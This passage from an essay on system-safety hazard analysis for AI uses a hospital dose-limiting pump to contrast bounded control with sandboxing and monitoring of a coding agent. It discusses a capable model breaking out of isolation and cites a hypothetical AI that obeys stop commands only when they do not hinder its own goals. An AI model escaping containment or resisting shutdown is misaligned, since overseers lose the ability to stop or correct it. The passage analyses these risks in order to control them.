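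A sceptic could reply that analysts need to know what the model might do before they can show that its surroundings, including the nurse, the checker and the monitoring, can cope with that behaviour.

The objection fails where the system around the model limits the harm by itself. Suppose the ward's drug requires 2 milligrams per kilogram, and engineers build a pump that takes the patient's weight from the bed scale and blocks any dose more than 20% above or below the required amount. A 60-kilogram patient will get between 96 and 144 milligrams or nothing, even if the model suggests 160 milligrams or 16,000. Engineers can establish this without understanding the model, although someone has to check the scale and the pump.

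Such a limit has drawbacks. A patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly may need only half the usual dose, and the pump would block that too. Engineers can widen the limits for such patients, but wider limits can also let through more of the model's wrong suggestions. The pump also now contains most of the knowledge the hospital bought the model for. In general, tighter limits reduce what the model contributes.

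Nobody knows how to state limits of this kind for an agent that writes software, because harmful and harmless programs can look very similar. Developers instead isolate the agent and monitor what it does. The objection is much stronger here, because whether the barrier holds depends on the model's abilities. Although a cleverer language model cannot push more of the drug through a pump that enforces its own limits, a model as good at hacking as Astra may be able to get through a software barrier that held its predecessor. The analysts would need an upper bound on the model's abilities, which they do not have.

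Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a loss scenario in which an AI system has different goals from those its designers intended and obeys a command to stop only when obeying does not interfere with its own goals. The control structure would look complete on paper, with a person, a stop command and feedback. They can name misaligned goals as a cause of lost control, but they put solving alignment outside the paper's scope. They also cover only a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains AI, leaving out systems in which an AI is the controller and groups of interacting agents. They describe the framework's use for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as an open question.

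Hospitals already rely on nurses, whose behaviour nobody can bound either. On a single ward, a model is comparable to a nurse, but when many hospitals use the same model, they can all have the same problem at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals independently has a 1% chance that a nurse will develop some dangerous habit. About ten hospitals will have the problem. If all 1,000 instead use one model, and there is a 1% chance that its next version will have the habit, the average is still ten, but the actual number will be either none or 1,000. Hospitals also have long experience of how nurses go wrong, but they have had very little time to learn how any particular model does.

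Barrett and colleagues give a different reply. If a system is uncontrollable, modelling it can help its designers see that they should not build it. Dobbe similarly suggests that system safety could help people decide when using AI is a good idea. On this view, an analysis that finds no adequate control has succeeded, because it gives a reason to limit or reject the system's use.

The reply works best when analysts go through the uses one at a time and ask what would limit the harm if the model behaved as badly as it could. For the ward, the result might look like this:

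| What the model does | What limits an overdose | What the hospital could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a dose, which the pump accepts only within fixed limits | The pump | Allow it, with a procedure for patients who need an unusual dose |
| Suggests any dose, which a nurse confirms | The nurse's attention | Allow it only after measuring how many wrong doses nurses catch |
| Sets the dose and can also change the pump's limits | Nothing outside the model | Refuse it |

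The analysts can reach the third decision without estimating how often the model errs. They also do not need a complete list of hazards, because one serious uncontrolled hazard is enough for a refusal. But to approve the first use, they have to be fairly sure that they have not overlooked another way it could cause harm.

Assuming the worst can lead people to reject too many uses. A chatbot that gives free-form advice could in principle talk someone into almost anything, and nothing outside the model reliably prevents it. The standard in the third row would therefore require a hospital to forbid every chatbot, including those that help patients understand their treatment. People deciding on such uses have to weigh the benefits against imperfect test evidence of how the model usually behaves. Hazard analysis can show that a decision relies on this evidence, but not whether the evidence is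 good enough.

Deciding whether to train a more capable model is also harder than refusing a use. Before training, there is no specific setting to map, and nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not address whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems, which fits poorly with their reply. Koessler and Schuett recommend assessing risks before training, and cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should do so. They add that a company needs procedures to ensure that the results affect its decisions.

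A developer could begin by treating the training run itself as the use to be analyzed. The control structure would include the staff who can halt the run, the monitoring that informs them, and the isolation that keeps the model off the internet. Analysts would then ask which of these would still work if the model were much more capable than expected. If they can point only to the isolation, and such a model could break it, the developer has a reason to postpone the run without having to predict what the model will do.
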